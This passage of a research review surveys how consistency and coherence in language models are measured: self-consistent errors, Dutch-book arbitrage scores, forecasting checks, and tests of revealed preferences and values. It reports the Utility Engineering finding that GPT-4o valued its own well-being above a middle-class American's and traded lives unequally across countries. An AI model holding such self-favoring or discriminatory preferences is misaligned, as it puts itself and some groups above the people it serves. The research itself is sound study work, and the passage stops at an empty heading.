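Scores are hard to compare because terms lack standard definitions. "Self-consistency" can mean choosing the most common of several answers, having no loops among comparisons, or agreeing across different prompts. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) use it to mean that a model's evaluation of its own output is favorable. They ask a model to produce something, such as an example of a concept, and then ask the same model whether the result meets the original instructions.

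A model that answers "yes" to everything gets perfect pairwise agreement, zero entropy and no violations of rules like the one about birds and lungs. Including opposites exposes the problem, because the model would answer "yes" to both "Is a kiwi a bird?" and "Is it false that a kiwi is a bird?" Lin and colleagues similarly ask about each pair in both orders in their comparisons, so a model that always answered "before" would have an inconsistency score of 100%.

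Mancoridis and Hitzig adjust for agreement that could occur by chance:

adjusted score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For a yes-or-no test, they set chance agreement at 50%, so 50% agreement scores 0 and 100% scores 1. This doesn't correct for a bias toward saying yes, so a model that approved everything would still score 1 where approval counts as consistent. They acknowledge that separating this bias from real consistency needs more work.

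Two answers can also match even though the reasoning behind them conflicts. To detect this, *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* has a model repeatedly compare its own solutions in pairs and measures how stable the resulting rankings are. Combining this measure with answer agreement improved detection of unreliable reasoning on logic and mathematics problems, but the rankings were uninformative on factual recall. In *GRAPHEVAL*, Revalor, Quer and colleagues (2026) measure whether the steps behind an answer fit together. Their uncertainty score rose as the stated reasoning became less faithful in 89% of the set-ups they tested.

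### Errors that repeat every time

A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that a model gives every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) take the answer the model gives with no randomness and 15 more sampled at temperature 0.5. They count an error as self-consistent only if all 16 answers have the same wrong meaning.

Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on trivia and science questions, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. If newer models follow the same pattern, consistency tests will detect a shrinking share of their mistakes.

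Darshan and colleagues measured how often models repeat errors, using a looser definition. They asked each question three times to each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When all three answers were wrong, they counted the error as repeated if at least two of the answers matched. For example, when asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, one model answered "baseball" all three times, but Noto is a footballer.

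| Model | Repeated errors as a share of wrongly answered questions |
|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 65–77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62–67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59–77% |
| Dream 7B | 16–30% |

Each range covers three sets of questions. The definition strongly affects such figures. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a question 95% of the time and other wrong answers the rest of the time. Under the looser definition, the question would count as a repeated error about 99% of the time. Under the strict one, all 15 sampled answers would match the usual answer only 46% of the time.

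Tan and colleagues tested four kinds of error detector on both types of error. They scored each detector by the fraction of the time it rated a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
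|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of several answers | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probability of the words in the answer | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Model's own estimate that the answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Same classifier, plus one trained on another model's activity | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors, but it was no better than guessing on self-consistent errors, where it scored 0.36 to 0.54 across the four models tested. This follows almost directly from the definition of semantic entropy. When every answer has the same meaning, entropy is zero or close to it, so few correct answers can have lower entropy.

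Darshan and colleagues found a similar gap but warned that it is partly circular, because they used agreement both to define repeated errors and to detect them. When they measured variation in other ways, the gap shrank but remained for all four models on all three sets of questions.

Ganesh and colleagues concluded that four detectors, including one based on repeated sampling, mainly measure whether an answer is stable rather than whether it is true. They made 12 comparisons of average scores across 16 models, one for each detector on each of three sets of questions. The scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the comparisons, but between correct and incorrect answers in only 6.

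A second model can help because different models often repeat different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of those cases. Tan and colleagues therefore ran the first model's answer through a second model and trained a classifier on the second model's internal activity. Larger models from a different family usually helped most. Unlike consistency tests, this approach needs labeled examples.

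Many models make some of the same mistakes, so a second model is less likely to help with those. In one group of spatial questions in the exam by Kelly and colleagues, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors.

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, propose a detector that needs only one model but requires access to its weights. It uses the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how changing each weight would affect the probability of an answer. The detector computes the gradient for the model's own answer, adds a little random noise to the numbers that represent the question, and computes the gradient again. If g is the first gradient and g′ the second, then

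score = size of g × (1 − cosine of the angle between g and g′)

The score is high when the gradient is large and the noise easily changes the gradient's direction. Liew and colleagues hypothesize that well-learned facts, unlike memorized errors, withstand the noise because they come from many varied training examples. They report that the method detects confident errors much better than entropy does.

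More consistent models may repeat more mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared ten models on medical errors that doctors had confirmed. Models that more often approved their own work also tended to repeat more of these errors, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy on medical exam questions. This evidence is limited because the sample was small, and dropping one of the 12 consistency tests substantially weakened the link. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict how often the model repeated errors about it. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a change in one model's consistency would mean after an update.

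Ganesh and colleagues also found that giving models a search tool that retrieved Wikipedia passages made them reliably correct on more questions but less consistent on others. Many questions that the models had previously gotten wrong every time now received varying answers, partly because different wordings of a question retrieved different passages.

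## Tests of whether a model's probabilities fit together

Probabilities can contradict each other to different degrees. If a model gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and a 60% chance of failing, at least one figure is wrong, but the conflict would be worse at 90% and 90%. The standard way to measure such conflicts is to calculate how much a bettor could earn from them without risk.

### De Finetti's theorem and the sure profit

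A probability can be treated as the price at which the forecaster must buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Suppose the forecaster's probabilities that a bill will pass and that it will fail add up to 1.2. A bettor can then sell the forecaster one ticket on each outcome for a total of $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor hands back $1 and keeps 20 cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss in this way is called a Dutch book.

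Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows a Dutch book exactly when it is incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution fits all of it. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use this theorem to define a measure called the arbitrage profit, which is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked. The stake is the face value of the tickets, so the bettor above stakes $2 and the arbitrage profit is 0.10.

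To calculate it, list the finest outcomes that the questions distinguish. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. Let bᵢ be the number of tickets the bettor buys on event i, with a negative number for tickets sold. Then

maximize t, with Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every outcome j, and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

The bettor may stake up to $1 in total and chooses the bets that maximize profit in the worst outcome. Finding these bets is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly unless the list of outcomes is very long.

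The largest profit a bettor can guarantee with $1 staked also equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, where distance means the largest gap on any one event. For the bill, the nearest coherent set is 50% and 50%, and each figure has to move by 0.10. If a coherent set gives the true chances, the bettor's average profit can't exceed the distance from that set to the stated prices, and a guaranteed profit can't exceed the average. This is true whichever coherent set gives the true chances, so the guaranteed profit can't exceed the distance to the nearest one. The minimax theorem shows that the best bets reach this limit.

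In an example from Andrews and Sarkar's data, a model estimated how a stock's return on the next trading day would compare with its usual variation. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. Suppose a ticket on each range is priced at the model's probability and pays $1 if the return lands in that range. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range for about 26.1 cents in total and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for about 27.2 cents. If the return lands in the wide range, the payouts cancel, and otherwise no ticket pays. The bettor keeps about 1.1 cents either way, an arbitrage profit of 0.011.

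The arbitrage profit belongs to the same family as the inconsistency measures for knowledge bases. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, credits Glauber De Bona and Marcelo Finger with showing in 2015 that, in probabilistic logic, measures based on distance and measures based on Dutch books coincide. Like an absolute measure of a knowledge base, the arbitrage profit can't fall when a tester adds questions. But it doesn't add up separate conflicts. If two groups of questions have no logical connection, the profit for both together is the larger of their separate profits. An update that spread equally bad contradictions from one topic to ten would leave the pooled score unchanged, so scoring each topic separately and averaging the results is better.

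### How incoherent recent models are

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 combinations of a stock and a date, collecting 365,100 answers. They divided the stock's next-day return into four ranges and asked for the probability of each of the 14 events made up of one, two or three of those ranges, such as "the return falls in one of the two outer ranges". They asked each question in a new session, so the model couldn't see its other answers.

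The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, had an average arbitrage profit of 0.002, or a fifth of a cent per dollar. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.199, nearly a hundred times as much. Accuracy, measured by the Brier score, varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not).

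The two rankings still agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. More coherent models therefore tended to be more accurate, although coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy.

Measured incoherence was higher when the questions had more logical links. With the number of questions held fixed, arbitrage profit was about 0.001 higher when an extra equation linked the questions about two stocks, and 0.002 higher when one linked the questions about two days. These increases are substantial for GPT-OSS-120B, whose profit on the basic questions was 0.002.

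The wording of the prompt mattered too. The researchers tested its effect only on GPT-OSS-120B.

| Change to the prompt | Effect on arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Ask all 14 questions together | Falls almost to zero |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Falls |
| List how often past returns fell in each range | Falls |
| Name the company | Rises slightly |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Rises a lot |
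| Tell the model to count past returns before estimating | Rises a lot |
| Add an irrelevant remark | Usually rises, in some cases about tenfold |

The irrelevant remarks included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a mention of a phone battery at 70%. The largest increases came from an optimistic remark and from one in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but guessed 70%. A guess like that may pull the estimates for an event and its opposite toward the same number.

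Randomness explains little of this model's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. A tester who checked only repeat consistency would have found it very stable. Anyone comparing two versions of a model also needs to use identical prompts, because one stray remark in the wording can change the score more than many updates would.

### Consistency checks on forecasts

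A tester can also check individual rules of probability. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) built ten such checks and applied them to models from 2024. They used 242 questions from prediction markets and 1,000 generated automatically from news articles. All had known answers, so the researchers could compare each forecaster's consistency with its Brier score.

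Their profit measure differs from Andrews and Sarkar's because the price moves as the bettor trades. For an event with stated probability p and its opposite with stated probability q, the sure profit is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

If one forecaster gives an event and its negation probabilities of 50% and 60%, and another gives them 89% and 1%, both miss the required total of 100% by ten points. Andrews and Sarkar's measure therefore gives both pairs an arbitrage profit of 0.05. Paleka and colleagues' formula gives the first pair a score of 0.010 and the second 0.057. The second score is higher because the formula is more sensitive near 0% and 100%, where the difference between 1% and 11% counts for more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

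The table shows how closely several checks tracked accuracy. A positive correlation means that forecasters with fewer violations were more accurate.

| Check | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A and B = chance of A × chance of B given A | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A and B" fits with A and with B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| A and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
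| "A or B" fits with A and with B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Each figure comes from only about a dozen forecasters, some of which are the same model with a different prompt. The researchers also left out forecasters that did worse than guessing 50% every time. Better models are probably both more consistent and more accurate, which would explain part of the correlation. But general ability doesn't seem to explain all of it, because error rates on a broad test of academic knowledge correlated less strongly with forecasting accuracy than consistency did (0.55 for market questions and 0.38 for news).

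There is also a mathematical reason to expect a link. Suppose the forecaster who gave a 60% chance both to the bill passing and to it failing changes both figures to 50%. Whether or not the bill passes, the total squared error falls from 0.52 to 0.50. In general, moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent set, measured by squared distance, reduces the total squared error in every possible outcome by at least the squared distance moved. Individual forecasts can still get worse, because the guarantee covers only the total.

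Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted the model's forecast to fit the answers. The adjusted forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but they did not reliably become more accurate or do better on other checks.

### Coherence and calibration

Kato (2026) shows in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* that a forecaster can be calibrated on each question, with stated chances that match how often events happen, and still be incoherent. Suppose an event happens on half of all days. Each day a forecaster gives it 0% or 100% and is always right, but gives a 50% chance to the event not happening. Both sets of forecasts are calibrated, yet each day's two forecasts add up to 50% or 150% instead of 100%.

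Incoherence can still prove a minimum amount of miscalibration, much as disagreement proves a minimum error rate. Kato derives the largest lower bound on miscalibration that a tester can prove without knowing any outcomes. This bound can be well below the average distance from coherence. In one example that distance is 3/16, but a tester can prove a calibration error of only 1/16 for the questions taken separately. In tests of four real classifiers, Kato's method proved calibration errors of 0.029 to 0.194 in all seven cases that reached the final stage.

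The exact minimum would be awkward to monitor over time. In one of Kato's examples, an arbitrarily small change in the answers raises it from zero to more than 1/4, and rounding the answers to two decimals brings it back to zero. Kato therefore proposes a smoother version that changes only slightly when the answers change slightly.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) argue that calibration and coherence are largely separate in language models. Their set of tests, CoherenceBench, covers the rules of probability, sensitivity to rewording, and how well confidence matches correctness. One test uses two-step questions, such as "In which country was the author of *Dracula* born?" A model should be at least as confident about the easier question "In which country was Bram Stoker born?" The researchers estimated a Qwen model's confidence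 by sampling 16 answers and taking the share that agreed. The model was less confident about the easier question in 31% of cases.

A low violation rate can result from overconfidence. The rate was only 4.9% when calculated from the model's own reports of its confidence, but the model reported near-certainty about almost everything, which left little room for one question to score higher than another. Its reports were also much worse calibrated than the sampled estimates.

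The evidence that calibration and consistency are separate properties is mixed. Matta and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version that had further preference training. Calibration error fell from 0.365 to 0.325, while violations of the multiplication rule for two-step questions grew by 15%. But asking a smaller Llama model to reason step by step reduced calibration error by 22% and those violations by 41%. The researchers also had to assume that how often a model gives an answer across samples reflects how strongly it believes that answer.

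These results are compatible with the correlation of 0.91 in Andrews and Sarkar's data. That correlation compares models of very different ability, whereas a warning sign of drift has to detect changes between versions of one model.

### Whether models act on the probabilities they state

Coherent probabilities would mean little if a model didn't use them to make decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models four medical tasks, asking for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate session, for a diagnosis. Their main test was whether a model's decision contained information that its stated probability left out. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 30% chance of disease but diagnoses the disease only in the first group. If the first group turns out to be ill more often, the model used information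 that the 30% didn't capture.

This happened in all 16 combinations of model and task, though the gap was small for the strongest models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the outcome, compared with using the probability alone, by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama-4 Scout.

The same study tested whether the models' stated probabilities were coherent with each other. For example, if half of all patients exercise, and a model gives a 10% risk to those who do and 30% to those who don't, it should give 20% to a patient whose habits are unknown. The models usually broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical program did. Models whose decisions matched their stated probabilities didn't necessarily do well on this test, so neither test can replace the other.

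Smolin and Wilder inferred a single underlying belief from many different answers and found that the probabilities that capable models state measure that belief fairly well. They also found that the belief changes as a model reasons, so two probabilities from different stages of reasoning may differ for a good reason.

A model's probabilities can also change when it answers the same question repeatedly. If no new information arrives, a coherent forecaster's expected future probability equals its current one. Suppose a model predictably moves from 60% to 75% as it keeps answering. A bettor could buy a bet that pays $1 for 60 cents and, on average, sell it for 75. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports a temporary shift of this kind in language models, which a training penalty substantially reduced. On multiple-choice questions, the penalty also improved calibration without reducing accuracy.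 The "drift" in the title is a change within a series of answers, not between versions of a model.

### Whether models ought to be coherent

Philosophers disagree about whether incoherence is a fault in a language model. Thomas Hofweber and colleagues argued in 2024 that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others. Simon Goldstein has argued that a system built to predict the next word is bound to give incoherent probabilities.

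Dragonevskiy gives a simple case where perfect prediction produces incoherence. Suppose one author wrote half of the training text and asserts a claim, while another wrote the other half and denies it. The first author wrote 80% of the formal passages, and the second wrote 80% of the casual ones. A perfect predictor of this text gives the claim a probability of 80% when the question is formal and 20% when it is casual. If the model traded at those probabilities, a bettor could sell it a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 80 cents, buy the ticket back for 20 cents and keep 60 cents. More data wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the text correctly.

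Dragonevskiy accepts that the model has done nothing irrational, since style is evidence about who is writing, but points out that a user's choice of style is no evidence about whether the claim is true. On this view, coherence is the right standard for a model that people rely on for answers, but not for one that imitates authors. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) similarly suggests that testers give a model one role, such as weather forecaster, and check for coherence only within that role.

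Supporters of the norms can also appeal to a view that Smolin and Wilder quote from Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. Having beliefs would then require some coherence, but the coherence need not be perfect, because the predictions only have to be good enough. Smolin and Wilder note that people's probabilities are incoherent too.

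We can use incoherence as a warning sign without settling this dispute, as long as a model's incoherence stays fairly steady until an update disturbs its beliefs or values.

### Training models to be coherent

Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as a training penalty, since developers can calculate it without knowing the correct answers. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou trained a model with a penalty for allowing Dutch books. The model became more coherent than one trained to match labeled answers, including on kinds of data it hadn't trained on.

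In experiments that show what can go wrong, Dragonevskiy trained two versions of a small Qwen model on true and false statements. One was a control; the other also received a penalty for incoherence between a statement and its negation, and between two formats of the same question. In a later experiment, Dragonevskiy weakened the penalty, added a "truth anchor" that rewarded accurate probabilities on known facts, and kept the best version from each run.

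| Training | Conflict between a statement and its negation | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 55% |
| Facts only | 0.331 | 86% |
| Facts and penalty | 0.003 | 79% |
| Facts, penalty and truth anchor | 0.0015 | 85% |

Two of the four runs with the penalty but no anchor collapsed. Dragonevskiy found that a model could collapse by giving every statement a probability of 50%, which is coherent but useless, or by giving extreme probabilities that fitted together but no longer matched the truth. With the anchor, eight of ten runs met the stability standard.

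Training only on correct facts greatly improved accuracy but also raised incoherence, so an alarm set to detect any rise in incoherence would have falsely flagged an update that improved the model. In a repeat with ten runs, the conflict with negations rose only to 0.282 and varied so much between runs that the increase may be chance. But conflicts in chains of comparisons, such as "A is taller than B, and B is taller than C", rose about fivefold both times, from 0.004 to 0.020. These results come from one author's work on small models and template questions, and the effect may depend on the kind of training. Andrews cites research in which training a model on the outcomes of forecasts made it more coherent, even though coherence wasn't a target.

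Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, trained small models to keep their probabilities stable and to act on them. For example, if the penalty is 100 for helping a student unnecessarily and 1,000 for failing to prevent a dropout, the model should help whenever its probability that the student will drop out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. The training targets were the model's own earlier probabilities, whether or not they were accurate. The models became much more coherent, and the improvement carried over to new subjects. But this training would have preserved a mistaken belief and made it harder to detect from the model's decisions.

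Once developers train a model against a measure of incoherence, a low score is weaker evidence that the model is sound, because the collapsed models also scored well. A later rise in the score might still be informative if the next update omits the penalty, but none of these studies tested that.

Consistency checks should remain more useful if developers leave them out of training. Dragonevskiy trained a Phi-3.5 model with the penalty, using statements that began "it is not the case that". Its conflict score was almost exactly zero on that wording and 0.005 on "it is false that", which the training had not used. A control model scored 0.126 on the new wording. The training had therefore made the model more coherent even on new wording, but testing only the trained wording would have overstated its coherence.

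## Tests of whether a model's preferences and stated values fit together

Preferences can contradict each other just as probabilities can. Suppose a model prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. If it has tea, a trader can charge it a cent to swap the tea for water, another to swap the water for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for tea. The model ends up with the tea it started with and three cents less. Economists call this a money pump, and it exposes incoherent preferences the way a Dutch book exposes incoherent probabilities.

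### Cycles in purchases

A purchase reveals more than a choice between two drinks, because the buyer turns down everything else the same money could have bought. If someone buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more, x is "revealed preferred" to y. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictory cycles. If one or more purchases rank x at least as high as y, directly or through a chain, the buyer must never choose y when x would have been cheaper. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when a single well-behaved utility function, which scores every bundle, can explain them all.

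Suppose a model buys apples and bread on two days.

| Price of an apple and a loaf | Bought | Spent | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $2 | 1 apple, 2 loaves | $5 | $4 |
| $2 and $1 | 2 apples, 1 loaf | $5 | $4 |

Each day the model could have had the other bundle for less, so each purchase ranks above the other and the pair violates GARP.

The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious such violations are. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) calls it arguably the most common measure of its kind. It counts a comparison only if the rejected bundle was cheap enough:

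x counts as preferred to y only if cost of y ≤ e × amount spent on x

The index is the largest e between 0 and 1 at which no contradiction remains. In the example, lowering e from 1 to 0.8 lowers the limit from $5 to $4, which is what the other bundle cost. Neither bundle is then strictly cheaper than the limit, so the contradiction disappears and the index is 0.8, as if the model had wasted a fifth of its money.

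Andrews points out a flaw in the index. If the other bundle had cost the full $5 on the first day, the two purchases would still contradict each other. But any e below 1 would remove the first day's comparison, so the index would be 1. Money pump indices avoid this flaw by measuring how much money a trader could make from the contradiction. In the original example, a trader could buy each bundle for $4 at one day's prices, sell it to the model for $5 at the other day's prices, and make $2 on $10 of sales.

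An early test of a language model found almost no violations. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. They repeated this 100 times in each of four areas: investments, payments now or later, sharing with a stranger, and food. The average index was above 0.997 in every area, higher than for people who did the same tasks. The index dropped significantly when the researchers gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, or had the model pick from 11 listed bundles.

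A model can get a high score just by following a fixed habit. A model that always spends half its money on each good, whatever the prices, scores 1, and so does one that buys only apples or only bread. An update that switched a model from buying only apples to buying only bread would reverse its preferences without changing its score.

The same method works for moral questions. Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, gave models the same survey several times with different but overlapping sets of permitted answers. Picking an answer ranks it above the other permitted ones, so a model's choices can form contradictory cycles even without prices. According to Andrews, the models differed in their moral choices.

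### Choices under risk

GARP does not test how a model treats gambles. Economists study choices between gambles using the four axioms of expected utility theory, which together imply that a person ranks gambles by their average utility. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) turned each axiom into a test.

| Axiom | Test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Offer two options in both orders | The model picks whichever comes first |
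| Transitivity | Compare three options in pairs | The choices form a cycle |
| Continuity | Offer $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, with the chance of $30 rising from 0% to 100% | The model switches to the gamble, back to the $20, then to the gamble again |
| Independence | Offer a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases | The model prefers $30 to $20 but picks the gamble on $20 |

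Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that did not, across several model families. But in the continuity and independence tests, the model's instructions were to maximize its money, so those two tests show how well a model pursues an assigned goal and reveal little about whether it has stable preferences of its own.

### "Utility Engineering" and its critics

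Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large models do have such preferences, and about far more than money. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, usually ten times, and combined the answers into a probability of choosing each outcome.

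With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, so they tested only the most informative ones and fitted a utility model to the results. It gives each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², which allows for inconsistent answers. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better such a formula predicts choices it was not fitted to, the more coherent the preferences are.

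Predictions improved as models got larger. Cycles among three outcomes became rarer, falling below 1% in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results.

Some of these coherent preferences were objectionable. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how many lives in one country GPT-4o would trade for a life in another, and found that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

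These exchange rates need careful reading. The researchers fitted the utility of N lives in each country with a curve of the form a ln N + b. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is

exp(difference in b / a)

A rate of about ten can come from a difference of 2.3 with a = 1 or from a difference of 0.23 with a = 0.1. In the second case the model only slightly favors one country, and its choices barely depend on the number of lives. The models also had no option to answer that the two outcomes were equally good.

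*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) challenges the claim that large models' preferences are coherent. The researchers took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For instance, the versions might range from token to complete protection of a forest. After checks, 100 of these "ladders" remained. Models chose between every version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a better version over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a worse version over that statement. If it prefers A to B, and an improved A to the original A, but B to the improved A, its preferences form a cycle.

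When the versions on a ladder were compared with a given statement, the results had no reversal only 59.5% of the time on average. The models did recognize which versions were better, since they picked the better of two versions on the same ladder 97.3% of the time. Reasoning usually helped, but larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones.

| Model | No reversal, reasoning off | No reversal, reasoning on |
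|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The gap between this result and a cycle rate below 1% is smaller than it looks. Each ladder has six steps and fails if any one of them is reversed, even if the better version wins just one fewer of its 20 comparisons than the worse one. If steps failed independently, a failure rate of about 8% per step would produce the 59.5% average. The ladders also compare similar outcomes, where reversals are more likely than among the varied outcomes in *Utility Engineering*. Both studies found that a simple ranking largely predicts a model's choices, and they differ mainly in how fine a ranking they require.

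The ladder test also has a weakness, because a model that always chose the unrelated statement, however good the alternative became, would never show a reversal and would score 100%. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score but responded relatively little to the improvements.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar mix of consistency and instability in 12 models that chose between investment portfolios. The models rarely showed cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Their transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to 1, where 1 means no cycles. But adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one of the original two changed the odds of a model choosing one of those two over the other. Scores for this test ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 means the addition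 had no effect. The addition mostly affects how strongly a model prefers one portfolio, and would change its choice only when the original two are nearly tied.

### Consistency on value questionnaires

Questionnaires measure values more directly, for example by having a model rate how wrong an action is on a scale from 0 to 4. To score consistency, a tester compares answers that should match. Suppose four wordings of a question get the ratings 3, 3, 3 and 1. Three of the six pairs differ by 2 points and the others match, so the average gap is 1 point. Dividing by the largest possible gap, 4, gives an inconsistency of 25%.

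The same calculation works in other comparisons:

- **Related questions.** The tester reverses the scale for statements that express the opposite view. A model that strongly agrees both that patients may choose euthanasia and that doctors must never help a patient die gets a 4 and a 0.
- **Languages.** The tester compares translations of one question, so a translation error can look like a change of values.
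- **Answer formats.** The tester compares a multiple-choice answer with a free-text one, which a person or another model must first classify.

A model that always picks the midpoint of the scale scores perfectly on all of these tests, including the reversed statements. An update that replaced a model's firm but slightly variable opinions with constant neutral answers would therefore look like an improvement.

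Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested all four kinds of consistency in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They found models fairly consistent overall, but less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia. *SaGE* (2024) used an entropy score to measure how much the meaning of models' answers varied when moral questions were reworded.

More recent work partly supports these findings. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with different wordings, and with labels such as "Red" and "Blue" instead of "A" and "B". The resulting utilities correlated strongly. But a high correlation across hundreds of outcomes can hide reversals on a few. Ajayi and colleagues found that consistency depended heavily on the topic. With reasoning on, 89% of results about life and species had no reversal, compared with 43% for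 religion and 39% for personal freedom. They suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training data.

Many questionnaire studies do not measure consistency. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had models rate 116 short descriptions of bad behavior and compared their ratings with Americans' ratings. The models tended to judge cruelty and unfairness more harshly than people did, and disloyalty and disobedience less harshly. Larger models were further from the human average. For most models, Kirgis averaged ten answers to each question, so an average of 2 could mean that a model always answered 2, or that it answered 0 half the time and 4 the other half.

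### Whether the answers reflect values or format

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that surveys of models' cultural values may reflect the survey's design more than the model. It found that answers varied widely with question format, and that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not predict its agreement on others.

The order of the options has a particularly clear effect on models' choices. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical portfolios, 10 of the 12 models strongly favored one position, scoring below 0.3 on a scale where 1 means treating both positions equally. Mazeika and colleagues found that when models had no clear preference between two outcomes, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format does not allow a tie. As evidence, they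 show that treating such cases as 50–50 made the rest of a model's choices easier to predict.

That explanation supports the idea that models have preferences, but it also shows how a questionnaire can give a false alarm. Suppose a model answers "A" whenever it is indifferent between two options, and an update changes only that habit, so that it now answers "B". If the tester always lists the options in the same order, the model's answer will flip on every question where it is indifferent, as if its values had changed. Asking each question in both orders and averaging the results removes this error.

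Format effects don't make all the answers meaningless. Models' utilities correlate across languages and labels, and models pick the better version on a ladder 97% of the time, neither of which would happen if they responded only to format. The objection is strongest for close questions and for surveys that use a single format.

### Stated values and acted-on values

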